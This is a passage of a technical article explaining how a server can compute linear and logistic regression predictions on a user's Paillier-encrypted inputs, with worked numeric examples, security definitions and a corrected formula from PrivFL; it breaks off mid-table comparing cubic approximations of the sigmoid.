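# Oblivious regression prediction with additively homomorphic encryption: what the server and the user each learn

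## What is an oblivious regression prediction, and what should each side keep secret?

An oblivious regression prediction is a calculation between two parties who do not want to show each other their data. The server holds a regression model, a formula that predicts a number from a list of measurements. The user holds the measurements and wants the prediction. At the end, the user has learned the prediction but nothing about the formula beyond what the prediction reveals, and the server has learned nothing about the measurements. One of the simplest tools for this is additively homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add numbers it cannot read.

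Suppose a clinic sells a risk score for heart disease, and a patient wants her score without disclosing her test results. The clinic also has information to protect. *Machine Learning Classification over Encrypted Data* (Bost, Popa and colleagues, 2015) describes a very similar case, in which the model is built from earlier patients' records and can leak information about them, so the US health-privacy law HIPAA restricts its use. The clinic would see the patient's results if she sent them, and it would give away its model if it let her download it to compute the score herself. According to *Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN transformations* (Liu, Juuti and colleagues, 2017), giving out a model makes it harder to update, may let competitors get hold of it, and may leak the training data. Someone writing spam or a virus could also use a downloaded filter to practise getting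 past it.

### Linear and logistic predictions

A linear regression model with d features consists of d + 1 numbers, the weights θ = (θ0, θ1, ..., θd). For an input x = (x1, ..., xd) the model's prediction is the score

t = θ0 + θ1x1 + θ2x2 + ... + θdxd.

The server fits the weights to past data before any user arrives. Logistic regression then applies the sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(-t)), to the score t to get the probability that the input belongs to a class such as "will develop the disease". For a yes-or-no answer, the service compares this probability with a threshold. The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at t = 0, so if the threshold is one half, the service can just check the sign of t.

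As an invented example, suppose the clinic grades two test results from 0 to 4 and uses the weights θ = (-7, 1, 2). A patient with grades 2 and 2 scores -7 + 2 + 4 = -1. The sigmoid turns this score into a probability of about 0.27, which is below the threshold of one half, so the prediction is "low risk".

### The ideal outcome

Cryptographers usually define what the two sides want by imagining a third party whom both trust completely. The patient gives this party her results, the clinic gives it the weights, and it computes the prediction, gives it to the patient and forgets everything. A protocol, meaning a fixed exchange of messages between the two real parties, should do as well without the third party.

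| | User (patient) | Server (clinic) |
|---|---|---|
| Holds at the start | the input x | the weights θ |
| Sends in the ideal picture | x, to the trusted party | θ, to the trusted party |
| Sends in a basic encrypted protocol | a public key and the encrypted features | an encrypted result |
| Learns | the prediction, and whatever follows from it | nothing about x or the prediction |

Some information still isn't hidden. The patient has to know which features to supply, and the clinic sees how many ciphertexts arrive. For neural networks, Liu and colleagues likewise do not try to hide the sizes of the input and the model or the type of function used, though they note that a server can disguise its network with dummy layers.

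In *PrivFL*, Mandal and Gong (2019) took the word "oblivious" from that work on neural networks and defined oblivious prediction for regression. The server holds a private model θ, and the user holds a private input x and wants to learn h(θ, x), where h is the linear or logistic formula. The user should get this value without revealing anything about x to the server, and should learn nothing about θ "except what can be learnt from the output".

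Joye and Petitcolas (2019), in *PINFER*, break the same goal into three requirements and rank them "in decreasing importance":

1. Input confidentiality: the server learns nothing about x.
2. Output confidentiality: the server does not learn the prediction.
3. Minimal model leakage: the user learns nothing about the model beyond what the successive outputs reveal.

Mandal and Gong do not list output confidentiality separately, but it largely follows from hiding the input. The clinic knows its own weights, so it could learn something about the patient from the score. In the example, a clinic that saw the score -1 could conclude that x1 + 2x2 = 6, which leaves only three of the 25 possible pairs of grades.

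This ranking affected which protocols Joye and Petitcolas kept. They considered a very efficient variant of one of their protocols for yes-or-no answers, in which the user sends one ciphertext and gets back a single bit. They dropped it because any leak would have exposed the user's input. They kept a related protocol that might leak information about the weights, but warned that it "should be used with care".

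### What the output implies

Both definitions depend heavily on the clause about the output, because a useful prediction has to depend on the model. A patient who knows that her grades are 2 and 2, and who receives the score -1, also knows that θ0 + 2θ1 + 2θ2 = -1. That is a fact about the clinic's weights, and she would have learned it from the trusted third party too. In slides for a September 2019 talk on PINFER, Joye and Petitcolas stated the requirement more strongly, writing that the client "learns nothing about the ML model". No prediction service could meet that requirement if taken literally. The wording in their paper is accurate, and there they call leakage through the output unavoidable and do not count it as an attack.

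How much the output reveals about the model depends on what the server returns. If the patient gets only the label "low risk", she learns that θ0 + 2θ1 + 2θ2 is below zero, but not its exact value. Bost and colleagues take this as their ideal, in which the patient learns one bit, yes or no. Protocols that return the score and protocols that return only the label can therefore both be perfectly oblivious, yet reveal quite different amounts about the model.

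The number of queries a user may send also matters, because the user can choose inputs that expose the model instead of submitting a real patient's results. Goethals, Laur and colleagues (2004), in *On Private Scalar Product Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, describe a party who submits a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, so that the answer reveals one of the other side's secret numbers. They say no protocol can prevent this probing. Repeated queries can therefore let a user recover the weights from the answers, which is called model extraction. The definitions exclude this attack from the protocol's guarantee. Mandal and Gong assume that a bounded number of queries leaks nothing about the model, and leave countermeasures out of scope. Joye and Petitcolas suggest rounding the output or adding noise to it, and Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how fast each user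 can send requests.

### Encryption that allows addition

In a public-key encryption scheme, anyone who has the public key can encrypt a number, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt the result, called a ciphertext. In the basic protocol, the patient creates both keys, sends the clinic the public key and keeps the secret key.

With most encryption a ciphertext is useless until someone decrypts it. Additively homomorphic encryption permits two operations on ciphertexts, for which nobody needs the secret key. Writing E(a) for an encryption of the number a:

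- Addition: from E(a) and E(b), anyone can compute an encryption of a + b.
- Multiplication by a known constant: from E(a) and a whole number c, anyone can compute an encryption of c × a. This follows from addition, since 3a is a + a + a.

These operations cannot multiply two hidden numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption also allows this, so it can in principle evaluate any function, but it requires more computation. A score does not need it, because in each product θjxj the clinic knows its own weight θj and only the feature xj is hidden from it. The clinic can therefore multiply each encrypted feature by a known constant and add the results. PrivFL and PINFER both rely on this, and both can run on any additively homomorphic scheme that is secure enough, the best known being Paillier's.

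"Secure enough" here means semantically secure. In the test for this property, an opponent picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and has to say which it is. The scheme is semantically secure if no opponent with feasible computing time can do noticeably better than guessing at random. Since the opponent chooses the messages, the property protects even a number that can take only two values, such as the result of a yes-or-no test.

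For this to work, each encryption must use fresh randomness. If the number 2 always produced the same ciphertext, the clinic could encrypt 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the patient's public key and learn her grades by comparing the results with what she sent. With randomness, even her two identical grades produce ciphertexts that look unrelated. The protection is computational, meaning that it relies on the belief that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in any reasonable time. An opponent with unlimited computing power could still break it.

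### Semi-honest and malicious parties

A promise of secrecy also depends on an assumption about how the other side behaves. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but keeps all messages and tries to learn more from them than it should. For example, a semi-honest clinic computes the score correctly with its real weights, then studies the patient's ciphertexts. A malicious party may do anything, so a malicious clinic could return the encryption of a number unrelated to its model, and a malicious patient could encrypt values that no blood test could produce.

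In *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on security proofs, Lindell (2017) calls the semi-honest assumption very weak. A party who departs from the instructions even slightly, for instance by choosing its random numbers in a non-random way, may be able to break such a protocol completely. Lindell still considers these protocols useful because they prevent accidental leaks and often serve as a first step towards stronger protocols. Preventing accidental leaks can be enough for parties who basically trust each other and only want no record of their input to end up elsewhere. A hospital that wants to keep patient data off its servers for legal reasons fits this description fairly well, but a company that sells predictions to anonymous customers, some of whom may be competitors, does not.

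PrivFL, PINFER, MiniONN and the protocols of Bost and colleagues are all proven secure only against semi-honest parties. Goethals and colleagues write that the usual remedy is for each side to attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it followed the rules and reveals nothing else. They say such proofs are usually too slow for data mining.

### The simulation test

"Learns nothing" is hard to define because the parties already know some things. The clinic, for example, knows that its patients are adults and that most grades are low, and no protocol can take this knowledge away. Cryptographers therefore define the phrase using a thought experiment called simulation. A party's view of a protocol consists of its own input, its own random numbers and the messages it received. If the party could have produced a convincing fake of that view using only its own input and output, then it learned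 nothing new from the real messages.

In Lindell's formal version, a protocol is secure against semi-honest parties if there are two efficient algorithms, the simulators, that do the faking. For a prediction protocol they must achieve the following, where "≈" means that no feasible computation can tell the two sides apart:

- Server: Sim(θ) ≈ the server's view
- User: Sim(x, h(θ, x)) ≈ the user's view

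The full definition compares each view together with the parties' outputs, which makes a difference only when the function itself involves chance.

The clinic receives a public key and d ciphertexts. Its simulator creates a fresh key pair, encrypts zero d times, and outputs the public key and the ciphertexts. Semantic security means that the clinic cannot tell these ciphertexts from encryptions of the patient's real grades. So anything the clinic could work out from the real messages, it could also work out from encrypted zeros that it made itself, which contain no information about the patient.

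For the patient's side, the simulator is given the prediction. In the linear case, it encrypts the score t under the patient's public key and uses the result as the clinic's reply. Semantic security does not help here, since the patient holds the secret key and can decrypt the reply. The simulation works only if the clinic's real reply looks like a fresh encryption of t even to her, with no further trace of the weights. Because the simulator is given the prediction, the test covers only what the patient learns beyond what the output implies, so a protocol can pass it perfectly even if its predictions reveal a great deal.

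### Origins

A score is a scalar product (the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists) plus a constant. Methods for two parties to compute a scalar product privately are older than the name "oblivious regression prediction". Data-mining researchers proposed several around 2001 and 2002, mostly hiding the numbers with random noise rather than encryption. Goethals and colleagues showed that two of these schemes were insecure. When the secret list consisted mostly of zeros, one party could solve systems of linear equations to recover the other's list almost surely after a single run. They proposed instead a protocol in which one side encrypts its list with an additively homomorphic scheme and the other side computes on the ciphertexts. As they acknowledge, Rebecca Wright and Zhiqiang Yang had published essentially the same protocol for lists of zeros and ones that year.

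Prediction became a subject of its own in the 2010s. Graepel, Lauter and Naehrig (2012) showed that a computing service could run simple learning algorithms on encrypted data, using a scheme that allows a limited number of multiplications. *Private Predictive Analysis on Encrypted Medical Data* (Bos, Lauter and Naehrig, 2014) describes a method for medical predictions that hides the patient's data from the cloud, but everyone, including the patient, knows the model. A year later, Bost and colleagues kept both the user's data and the server's model secret for three common kinds of classifier, with running times from milliseconds to a few seconds on real medical data. They also tried general-purpose tools that can compute any function privately, but these ran out of memory on a small classification task, on a machine with 256 gigabytes. On an artificially simplified task, the general-purpose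 tools were about 500 times slower than the specialised protocols were on the full task.

PINFER and PrivFL followed in 2019. In PINFER, Joye and Petitcolas built on the work of Bost and colleagues and tried to reduce the exchange to one request and one reply. PrivFL, by Mandal and Gong, describes a larger system and is mostly about training. Many phones jointly fit a regression model while their data stay on the devices, and the system copes with phones that drop out halfway. The server then offers predictions to the same phones or to outside customers. This prediction step does not depend on the training protocol and works for any regression model the server holds, so it can be judged separately from training, alongside PINFER.

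## How does the server compute a linear prediction on numbers it cannot read?

The server raises each encrypted feature to the power of the matching weight and multiplies the results. In a suitable encryption scheme, multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them, so the product is an encryption of the score, which only the user can decrypt. The method is easiest to follow in the scheme that Paillier (1999) introduced in *Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes*. ISO (2019) included it as one of the two schemes in its standard for homomorphic encryption, which it confirmed as current in 2024.

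### Paillier encryption

The user picks two large random prime numbers p and q and multiplies them to get N = pq. The public key is N, and the secret key consists of p and q. A message is a whole number from 0 to N - 1. Arithmetic on messages works modulo N, which means that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by N. Ciphertexts are whole numbers modulo N², so a ciphertext has twice as many bits as N.

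To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random number r below N that shares no factor with N, and computes

E(m) = (1 + mN) × r^N mod N².

The first factor contains the message and the second hides it. Paillier's original formula has g^m in place of 1 + mN, where g is a suitable public number. Joye and Petitcolas use g = 1 + N. Then (1 + N)^m = 1 + mN modulo N², because all further terms of the expansion are multiples of N².

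To decrypt a ciphertext c, the holder of p and q removes the random factor:

1. Modulo N, the factor 1 + mN is simply 1, so c leaves the same remainder as r^N. Anyone who knows p and q can undo the N-th power by raising c to the exponent N^(-1) mod (p - 1)(q - 1). This gives r.
2. Dividing c by r^N modulo N² leaves 1 + mN. (Dividing by a number here means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied with it.)
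3. Subtracting 1 and dividing by N gives m.

The addition property follows from the formula. If E(a) uses the random number r and E(b) uses s, then

E(a) × E(b) = (1 + aN)(1 + bN) × (rs)^N = (1 + (a + b)N + abN²) × (rs)^N.

The term abN² is a multiple of N², so it vanishes, leaving (1 + (a + b)N) × (rs)^N. This is an encryption of a + b with the random number rs. Raising E(a) to the power c multiplies c copies of it together, which gives an encryption of ca. The inverse of E(a) is an encryption of -a, so the server can also handle negative constants.

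An encryption of zero is r^N, an N-th power. To check whether c contains a message m, an opponent could divide c by 1 + mN and test whether the result is an N-th power modulo N². Paillier proved that the scheme is semantically secure if and only if nobody can do this test efficiently without the secret key, which is called the decisional composite residuosity assumption. An opponent who factored N could decrypt everything, so N must be too large to factor. Breaking the scheme may be easier than factoring N, since Paillier seriously doubted that the two are equally hard.

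### The exchange of messages

The linear protocol is essentially the same in PrivFL and PINFER, and takes one request and one reply.

1. The user encrypts each feature separately and sends the server E(x1), ..., E(xd). In PINFER she sends her public key along with them, while Mandal and Gong assume that the server already has it.
2. The server computes E(t) = E(θ0) × E(x1)^θ1 × ... × E(xd)^θd mod N² and sends back this single ciphertext. It encrypts θ0 itself, with the user's public key.
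3. The user decrypts the reply and reads off the score t.

Each power E(xj)^θj is an encryption of θjxj, so the product of all the factors is an encryption of the score.

Suppose the patient's grades are 2 and 3, and the clinic's weights are θ = (4, 3, -1). The score is 4 + 3 × 2 - 3 = 7. The patient chooses the primes 5 and 7, so N = 35 and ciphertexts are numbers modulo N² = 1225. She encrypts her grades with the random numbers 2 and 3, and the clinic encrypts its constant term with the random number 4.

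| Party | Computation modulo 1225 | Ciphertext | Number inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | (1 + 2 × 35) × 2^35 | 53 | 2 |
| User | (1 + 3 × 35) × 3^35 | 642 | 3 |
| Server | 53³ | 652 | 6 |
| Server | 642^(-1) | 353 | -3 |
| Server | (1 + 4 × 35) × 4^35 | 359 | 4 |
| Server | 652 × 353 × 359 | 979 | 7 |

The patient sends 53 and 642 and gets back 979. To decrypt it, she needs the inverse of 35 modulo (5 - 1)(7 - 1) = 24, and that inverse is 11. The remainder of 979 modulo 35 is 34, and 34^11 mod 35 is also 34, so the random number in the reply is r = 34. Next, 34^35 mod 1225 is 1224, which is equivalent to -1. Dividing 979 by -1 gives -979, or 246 modulo 1225. The decrypted value is (246 - 1)/35 = 7.

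The clinic could factor 35 and decrypt the grades, so real moduli have thousands of bits. Joye and Petitcolas estimate message sizes for an N of 2,048 bits, a number with over 600 decimal digits. Mandal and Gong use a 3,072-bit modulus with a different additively homomorphic scheme, by Marc Joye and Benoît Libert, whose ciphertexts are half as long as Paillier's.

### Why the server encrypts its own constant

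The server encrypts θ0 in full, with a random factor, before adding it. Paillier lists a way to add a known constant that takes less computation. In the notation used here, the server would multiply the ciphertext by 1 + θ0N and leave out the random factor. The user would get the same prediction, but she would also get extra information about the weights, because the first step of decryption recovers the random number inside the reply.

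Without the fresh encryption, this number is r1^θ1 × ... × rd^θd mod N, where r1, ..., rd are the random numbers the user chose for her features. In the example, the patient would recover 2³ × 3^(-1), which is 26 modulo 35. She could then try different weights to see which ones give 26. Of the 81 pairs of whole numbers from -4 to 4, only (3, -1) and (1, -3) do. She also knows that the score is 7, so the constant term would have to be 4 for the first pair or 14 for the second, leaving two candidates for the clinic's model after a single prediction.

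A real model has too many combinations of weights for the user to try them all, but she could still confirm a guess, for instance that the clinic uses a certain published model. Goethals and colleagues warn of the same problem in a three-party version of their protocol, where one party raises ciphertexts to secret powers and passes them on. Unless that party re-randomises the ciphertexts, others can detect the secret powers by comparing ciphertexts.

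The server solves this by multiplying by a proper encryption of θ0, which brings in a new random number s that only the server knows. The user then recovers s × r1^θ1 × ... × rd^θd instead. Because s is random, every possible value of this product is equally likely, whatever the weights are. In the example, s is 4, which turns 26 into 34, the number the patient found when she decrypted the reply. A different s would have given a different number but the same score.

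The reply therefore looks exactly like a fresh encryption of t, even to the holder of the secret key, as the simulation test for the user's side requires. Cryptographers call this property circuit privacy. Mandal and Gong's proof that the user learns nothing else about the model relies on her seeing only an encryption of the output. This argument holds only because the server uses a fresh random number, which the proof does not mention. If a programmer replaced the encryption of θ0 with the faster shortcut, the predictions would stay the same but the guarantee would no longer hold. For the same reason, a server whose model has no constant term should still multiply its reply by a fresh encryption of zero.

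### Fractions and negative numbers

Paillier's scheme encrypts whole numbers, but features and weights are usually fractions and often negative. Both protocols use fixed-point encoding. The parties agree on a precision of P bits, multiply every number by 2^P and round the result to a whole number.

For example, if P = 4, the scale is 16. In a model with one feature, a feature value of 0.75 becomes 12 and a weight of -1.5 becomes -24. Their product is -288, which is the true product, -1.125, times 256. The scale is now 2^(2P) because multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales. The server cannot divide by 2^P after each multiplication to return to the original scale, as a computer would with unencrypted numbers, because the encryption does not support dividing and rounding a hidden number. It leaves the products at the larger scale, and the user divides by 2^(2P) after decryption.

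The server has to encode the constant term at the larger scale because it does not multiply that term by any feature. If θ0 is 0.5, the server encodes it as 0.5 × 256 = 128. The sum is then 128 - 288 = -160, and dividing by 256 gives the correct score, -0.625. If the server had scaled θ0 by 16 like the other weights, the user would have got about -1.09. Mandal and Gong state this rule. In PINFER it follows from treating θ0 as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, which is encoded as 2^P.

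Joye and Petitcolas set P to 53, the number of significant bits in the floating-point numbers that most programs use. With 30 features, and all features and weights between -1 and 1, the rounding errors in the score add up to less than 10^(-14). For linear regression, the encrypted prediction is therefore practically as accurate as an ordinary one.

Features do not naturally lie between -1 and 1, so someone has to rescale them. In PrivFL's training phase, the server sends the phones the average and standard deviation of every feature, and each phone rescales its own data. A model trained this way would give a wrong score to an outside customer who sends unscaled features. The server can either give her the same figures or adjust its weights and constant term so that the model accepts the original units. Adjusting the model reveals less, but it changes how large the weights and features can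 be, which matters for the limits below.

Both protocols use the upper half of the message space for negative numbers. Let M be the number of possible messages, which is N in Paillier's scheme. Then -3 is encoded as M - 3, because adding 3 to it gives M, which counts as zero. With N = 35, the messages 0 to 17 stand for themselves, and 18 to 34 stand for -17 to -1. The ciphertext 353 in the example decrypts to 32, which the patient would read as 32 - 35 = -3.

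### Overflow

A score outside the available range wraps around to a different number. Suppose the clinic extends its grades to run from 0 to 5, and a patient with grades 5 and 0 asks for a prediction. Her score should be 4 + 3 × 5 - 0 = 19. The reply decrypts to 19, but this message lies in the upper half, so she reads one of the model's highest scores as 19 - 35 = -16. Decryption works normally, and she gets no warning of the error.

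To rule this out, the parties need a bound B on the size of the score after scaling, so that t always lies between -B and B. That range contains 2B + 1 whole numbers, and each needs a message of its own, which gives PINFER's condition

M ≥ 2B + 1.

For N = 35, the largest permissible B is 17. With grades from 0 to 4, the clinic's scores range from 0 to 16, so the original example is safe.

Goethals and colleagues limit the inputs to their scalar product protocol instead. No entry in either list may exceed the square root of M/d, so the sum of d products cannot exceed M. With a message space of 1,024 bits and lists of about 65,000 entries, entries can still be up to 504 bits long.

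A realistic regression model needs only a small part of the message space. In Joye and Petitcolas's example, the model has 30 features, P is 53, and all weights and features lie between -1 and 1. Each term of the score is then at most 2^P × 2^P, and there are 31 terms including the constant, so B = 31 × 2^106. The protocol therefore needs a message space of about 112 bits, and a 2,048-bit Paillier key provides 2,048. Even the 256-bit message space that Mandal and Gong chose for their scheme would be large enough. A malicious user can exploit the unused space to extract more than one number from a reply.

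Software can also catch some overflows. The *Security Caveats* for python-paillier, a Python library for Paillier encryption, explain that the library uses only whole numbers up to about N/3 in size. It reserves the middle third of the message space, so any result there signals an overflow. With N = 35, the reserved messages are 12 to 23, and the library would have flagged the faulty score of 19. But it would miss a true score of 30, which lies above the reserved range and would be read as -5. Reserving these messages also lowers the largest usable score from 17 to 11. Choosing M from a reliable bound is therefore safer than relying on detection, and it adds no overhead with keys of normal size.

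### The dual version

The score multiplies each weight by its matching feature, so either one can be encrypted. The parties can therefore swap roles, with the server encrypting its weights and the user computing on the ciphertexts, which Joye and Petitcolas call the dual approach. Mandal and Gong also have the server encrypt its current weights when they train a model, and each phone computes with them, but for predictions they encrypt the user's features.

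In PINFER's dual version, the server creates the keys and publishes E(θ0), ..., E(θd) once. Each prediction then takes three steps:

1. The user picks a mask μ, a random number from the whole message space. She computes E(θ0) × E(θ1)^x1 × ... × E(θd)^xd × E(μ), which is an encryption of t + μ, and sends it to the server.
2. The server decrypts it and returns t + μ modulo M as a plain number.
3. The user subtracts μ modulo M and obtains t.

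The server holds the secret key here, so without the mask it would see the score. Say the score is 7, N is 35 and the patient picks the mask μ = 30. The masked score is 7 + 30 = 37, which is 2 modulo 35. The server decrypts the 2 and sends it to the patient, who computes 2 - 30 = -28, which is 7 modulo 35. The server learns nothing about the score from the 2, because every possible score has exactly one mask that gives 2, and all masks are equally likely. A score of -5 with a mask of 7, for example, would also give 2. The masking relies on sums wrapping around modulo N, although the score would be wrong if it wrapped around itself.

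The mask has to come from the whole message space to hide the patient's score. If she only chose masks from 0 to 9, a clinic that decrypted 20 would know that her score was between 11 and 20.

Encrypting μ with a fresh random number protects the user, as encrypting θ0 protected the server in the original protocol. Otherwise, the server could recover the random number inside the user's ciphertext and test possible features against it, as the patient tested possible weights above.

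| | Original version | Dual version |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the keys and can decrypt | user | server |
| Before the first prediction | no preparation beyond the user's key | server encrypts and publishes all d + 1 weights |
| User's work for each prediction | encrypts d features, decrypts the reply | computes the score on ciphertexts, encrypts a mask and later subtracts it |
| Server's work for each prediction | computes the score on ciphertexts, encrypts θ0 | decrypts one number |
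| User sends | d ciphertexts | one ciphertext |
| Server sends | one ciphertext | one plain number |

The dual version suits a user who wants many predictions from the same model, because she downloads the encrypted weights once and then sends only one ciphertext per prediction. It also shifts the risk of broken encryption from the user to the server. In the original version, someone who broke the encryption years later could read the user's features from a stored copy of the messages. In the dual version, they could read the whole model, because every user keeps an encrypted copy of it. The user's features are then safe even from an opponent with unlimited computing power, as long as the server created its keys properly and she chose her random numbers well.

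Because the server publishes its model in encrypted form, it has to encrypt and distribute the new weights whenever it retrains. Joye and Petitcolas suggest that the server could encrypt each user's copy under a separate key or replace its keys regularly.

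## How can addition alone produce a logistic regression prediction?

The server can return the encrypted score, as in linear regression, and leave the user to decrypt it and apply the sigmoid. Joye and Petitcolas proposed this in PINFER and showed that the user learns no more about the model from the score than from the probability. Mandal and Gong used a longer procedure in PrivFL, where the server and the user together evaluate a cubic polynomial that approximates the sigmoid.

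Both methods have to work around the fact that addition alone cannot compute the sigmoid. If the server starts from E(x1), ..., E(xd) and can only add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known constants, every result has the form a0 + a1x1 + ... + adxd. Such a result changes by the same amount each time a given feature rises by 1, whereas the sigmoid rises by 0.23 between the scores 0 and 1 but by only 0.01 between 4 and 5.

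### Letting the user apply the sigmoid

In PINFER, the messages for logistic regression are the same as for linear regression. After decrypting t, the user computes ŷ = σ(t) on her own device. The dual version works the same way, except that she subtracts her mask before applying the sigmoid.

At first sight this seems to give away too much, because the service promised a probability and the user also sees the score behind it. But she could have calculated the score from the probability anyway. Starting from ŷ = 1/(1 + e^(-t)):

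1. Taking the reciprocal of both sides gives 1/ŷ = 1 + e^(-t).
2. Subtracting 1 gives (1 - ŷ)/ŷ = e^(-t).
3. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives t = ln(ŷ/(1 - ŷ)).

The function is therefore injective, meaning that each probability belongs to exactly one score. In the first clinic example, a patient with grades 2 and 2 had the score -1 and the probability 0.2689. If the clinic had sent her only the probability, she could have recovered the score by computing ln(0.2689/0.7311) = -1.

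This also means the protocol passes the simulation test for the user's side, because the simulator can compute t from ŷ and then continue as in the linear case. Joye and Petitcolas point out that the argument works for every injective function of the score, including the hyperbolic tangent and several other functions common in neural networks.

The user gets the exact sigmoid, up to tiny rounding errors, and the server does no extra work.

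### When the score reveals more than the prediction

The argument depends on the user being entitled to the full probability. If the clinic promises only a probability rounded to two decimals, a patient who receives the score itself learns more than she was promised. A rounded result of 0.27 stands for any score between about -1.02 and -0.97, and a result of 1.00 for any score above 5.29. In the clinic's model, the scores -6 and -7 both give a probability that rounds to 0.00, so a patient with rounded results could not tell which of them she had.

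In this protocol, the server can add noise to a hidden number, because that only requires an addition, but it cannot round one. In a variant that Joye and Petitcolas describe, the server returns an encryption of t + ε, where ε is a small random number. This makes the prediction a little less accurate, but each reply reveals less about the weights.

The gap is much wider when the service promises only a class label, which depends only on the sign of the score. Joye and Petitcolas criticise an earlier protocol for support vector machines, classifiers that use just this sign, because the server returned the whole encrypted score. To return only the class, the parties need a private comparison.

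The argument also needs a small correction for models with more than two classes. *Scalable privacy-preserving cancer type prediction with homomorphic encryption*, a 2022 paper, describes such a model, which computes one score per cancer type. With K classes and scores t1, ..., tK, the probability of class k is

e^(tk) / (e^(t1) + ... + e^(tK)).

Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so this function is not injective. The probabilities reveal only the differences between scores, since tj - tk is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities of classes j and k. A server that returns all K scores therefore reveals one more number than the probabilities do. To avoid this, it can subtract the last score from each of the others, which again requires only addition, and return only the differences. The user can still compute every probability from them.

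### A cubic in place of the sigmoid

In PrivFL, the user never sees the score directly. Mandal and Gong replace the sigmoid with a cubic polynomial,

σ3(x) = q0 + q1x + q2x² + q3x³,

whose coefficients q0, ..., q3 are public. The server cannot evaluate this on a hidden score either, because t² and t³ are products of hidden numbers. The user can help, since she holds the secret key, but the server must first disguise the score. The protocol uses four messages, all encrypted under the user's key:

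1. The user sends E(x1), ..., E(xd).
2. The server picks a random mask r and computes the encrypted score E(t) as before. It multiplies this by E(r), which gives an encryption of z = t + r, and sends E(z).
3. The user decrypts z, computes z² and σ3(z), encrypts both and sends E(z²) and E(σ3(z)).
4. The server removes the effect of the mask and sends E(σ3(t)), which the user decrypts.

The server draws r uniformly from the whole message space, so z is equally likely to be any message, whatever the score. This hides the score from the user, just as the mask μ hid it from the server in PINFER's dual version. A simulator can imitate the second message by encrypting a random number.

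The user's second message contains only ciphertexts under her own key, so a semi-honest server learns nothing from it. However, the server relies on her to compute z² and σ3(z) correctly, and having her decrypt and re-encrypt values introduces risks that a single request doesn't have.

### Removing the mask

For the last step, the server needs a formula that expresses σ3(t) in terms of what it has: the mask r, the encrypted score E(t), and the two ciphertexts from the user. Substituting z = t + r into the cubic and multiplying out gives

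σ3(z) = σ3(t) + σ3(r) - q0 + 2q2rt + 3q3rt² + 3q3r²t.

The term -q0 appears because σ3(t) + σ3(r) counts the constant twice. The server knows r but has no encryption of t². It can get around this with t = z - r, which gives t² = z² - 2rt - r², because the user has supplied E(z²). Substituting this and solving for σ3(t) gives

σ3(t) = σ3(z) - σ3(r) + (q0 + 3q3r³) - 3q3rz² - (2q2r - 3q3r²)t.

Every hidden number on the right-hand side is now multiplied only by constants that the server knows. It can therefore compute

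E(σ3(t)) = E(σ3(z)) × E(z²)^(-3q3r) × E(t)^(-(2q2r - 3q3r²)) × E(q0 + 3q3r³ - σ3(r)).

The server encrypts the last factor itself, which also gives the reply fresh randomness.

As a check, take q = (1, 2, 0, 1), so that σ3(x) = 1 + 2x + x³. This cubic looks nothing like a sigmoid, but the identity holds for any coefficients. If t = 2 and r = 3, then z = 5, and the left-hand side is σ3(2) = 13. The terms on the right-hand side are:

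| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| σ3(z) | 136 |
| -σ3(r) | -34 |
| +(q0 + 3q3r³) | +82 |
| -3q3rz² | -225 |
| -(2q2r - 3q3r²)t | +54 |
| Sum | 13 |

Mandal and Gong print the formula with -(q0 + 3q3r³) instead of +(q0 + 3q3r³), and with 6q3r² instead of 3q3r² in the last term. In the example, their version gives 136 - 34 - 82 - 225 + 108 = -97. Both errors appear in the explanation of the method and in the step-by-step training and prediction protocols that use it. One gets the 6 by substituting for t² but forgetting the term 3q3r²t from the first expansion.

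The mistake does not affect the security argument for the corrected protocol, because the messages have the same form, but it would ruin the predictions. With a mask drawn from the whole message space, the wrong terms would be huge and differ from run to run, so anyone who programmed the printed formula would soon notice. Mandal and Gong's software probably used a correct version. They trained logistic models on five datasets with the same unmasking step and report accuracy very close to that of models from scikit-learn, a standard library without encryption.

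The identity also holds when the mask makes the numbers wrap around, because it uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Suppose N = 35 and the server picks r = 34 for the same score. Then z = 36, which is 1 modulo 35, so the user returns encryptions of z² = 1 and σ3(1) = 4. Since 34 is -1 modulo 35, the server's formula again gives 4 + 2 - 2 + 3 + 6 = 13. The user must compute σ3(z) with whole numbers modulo N. She should not convert z back to a fraction first, because z is random and has no meaning as a score.

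The coefficients are fractions, so they need scaling too. With a precision of P bits, the score has a scale of 2^(2P) and its cube a scale of 2^(6P). Mandal and Gong scale q3 by 2^P, q2 by 2^(3P), q1 by 2^(5P) and q0 by 2^(7P), so that every term of the cubic has the same scale, 2^(7P). Their message space is 256 bits, so P can be at most 36. The 53-bit precision in the PINFER example would need more than 371 bits, which a 2,048-bit Paillier key easily provides.

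### How close the cubic comes

Mandal and Gong fit their cubic to the sigmoid on the interval from -l to l, but do not state l or the coefficients. Other work on encrypted logistic regression gives suitable values.

Many early methods used Taylor polynomials, which match a function closely near one point. Bos and colleagues, for example, used one for their medical predictions. In *Secure Logistic Regression Based on Homomorphic Encryption*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2018) showed that these polynomials can be very inaccurate away from zero. The degree-9 Taylor polynomial gives 4.44 at a score of 4, where the true probability is 0.98, and 138 at a score of 8.

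Kim and colleagues instead chose the cubic with the smallest average squared error on the interval from -8 to 8. *Semi-Parallel logistic regression for GWAS on encrypted data* gives its coefficients in decimal form:

0.5 + 0.15012x - 0.001593x³.

Chen, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues (2018), in *Logistic regression over encrypted data from fully homomorphic encryption*, looked for the cubic with the smallest maximum error on the interval from -5 to 5, and obtained

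0.5 + 0.197x - 0.004x³.

Neither cubic has an x² term, because the sigmoid is symmetric, with σ(-x) = 1 - σ(x). By the same symmetry, the value for a negative score is 1 minus the table's value for the corresponding positive score.

| Score | Sigmoid | Cubic for -8 to 8 (Kim and colleagues) | Cubic for -5 to 5 (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.649 | 0.693 |
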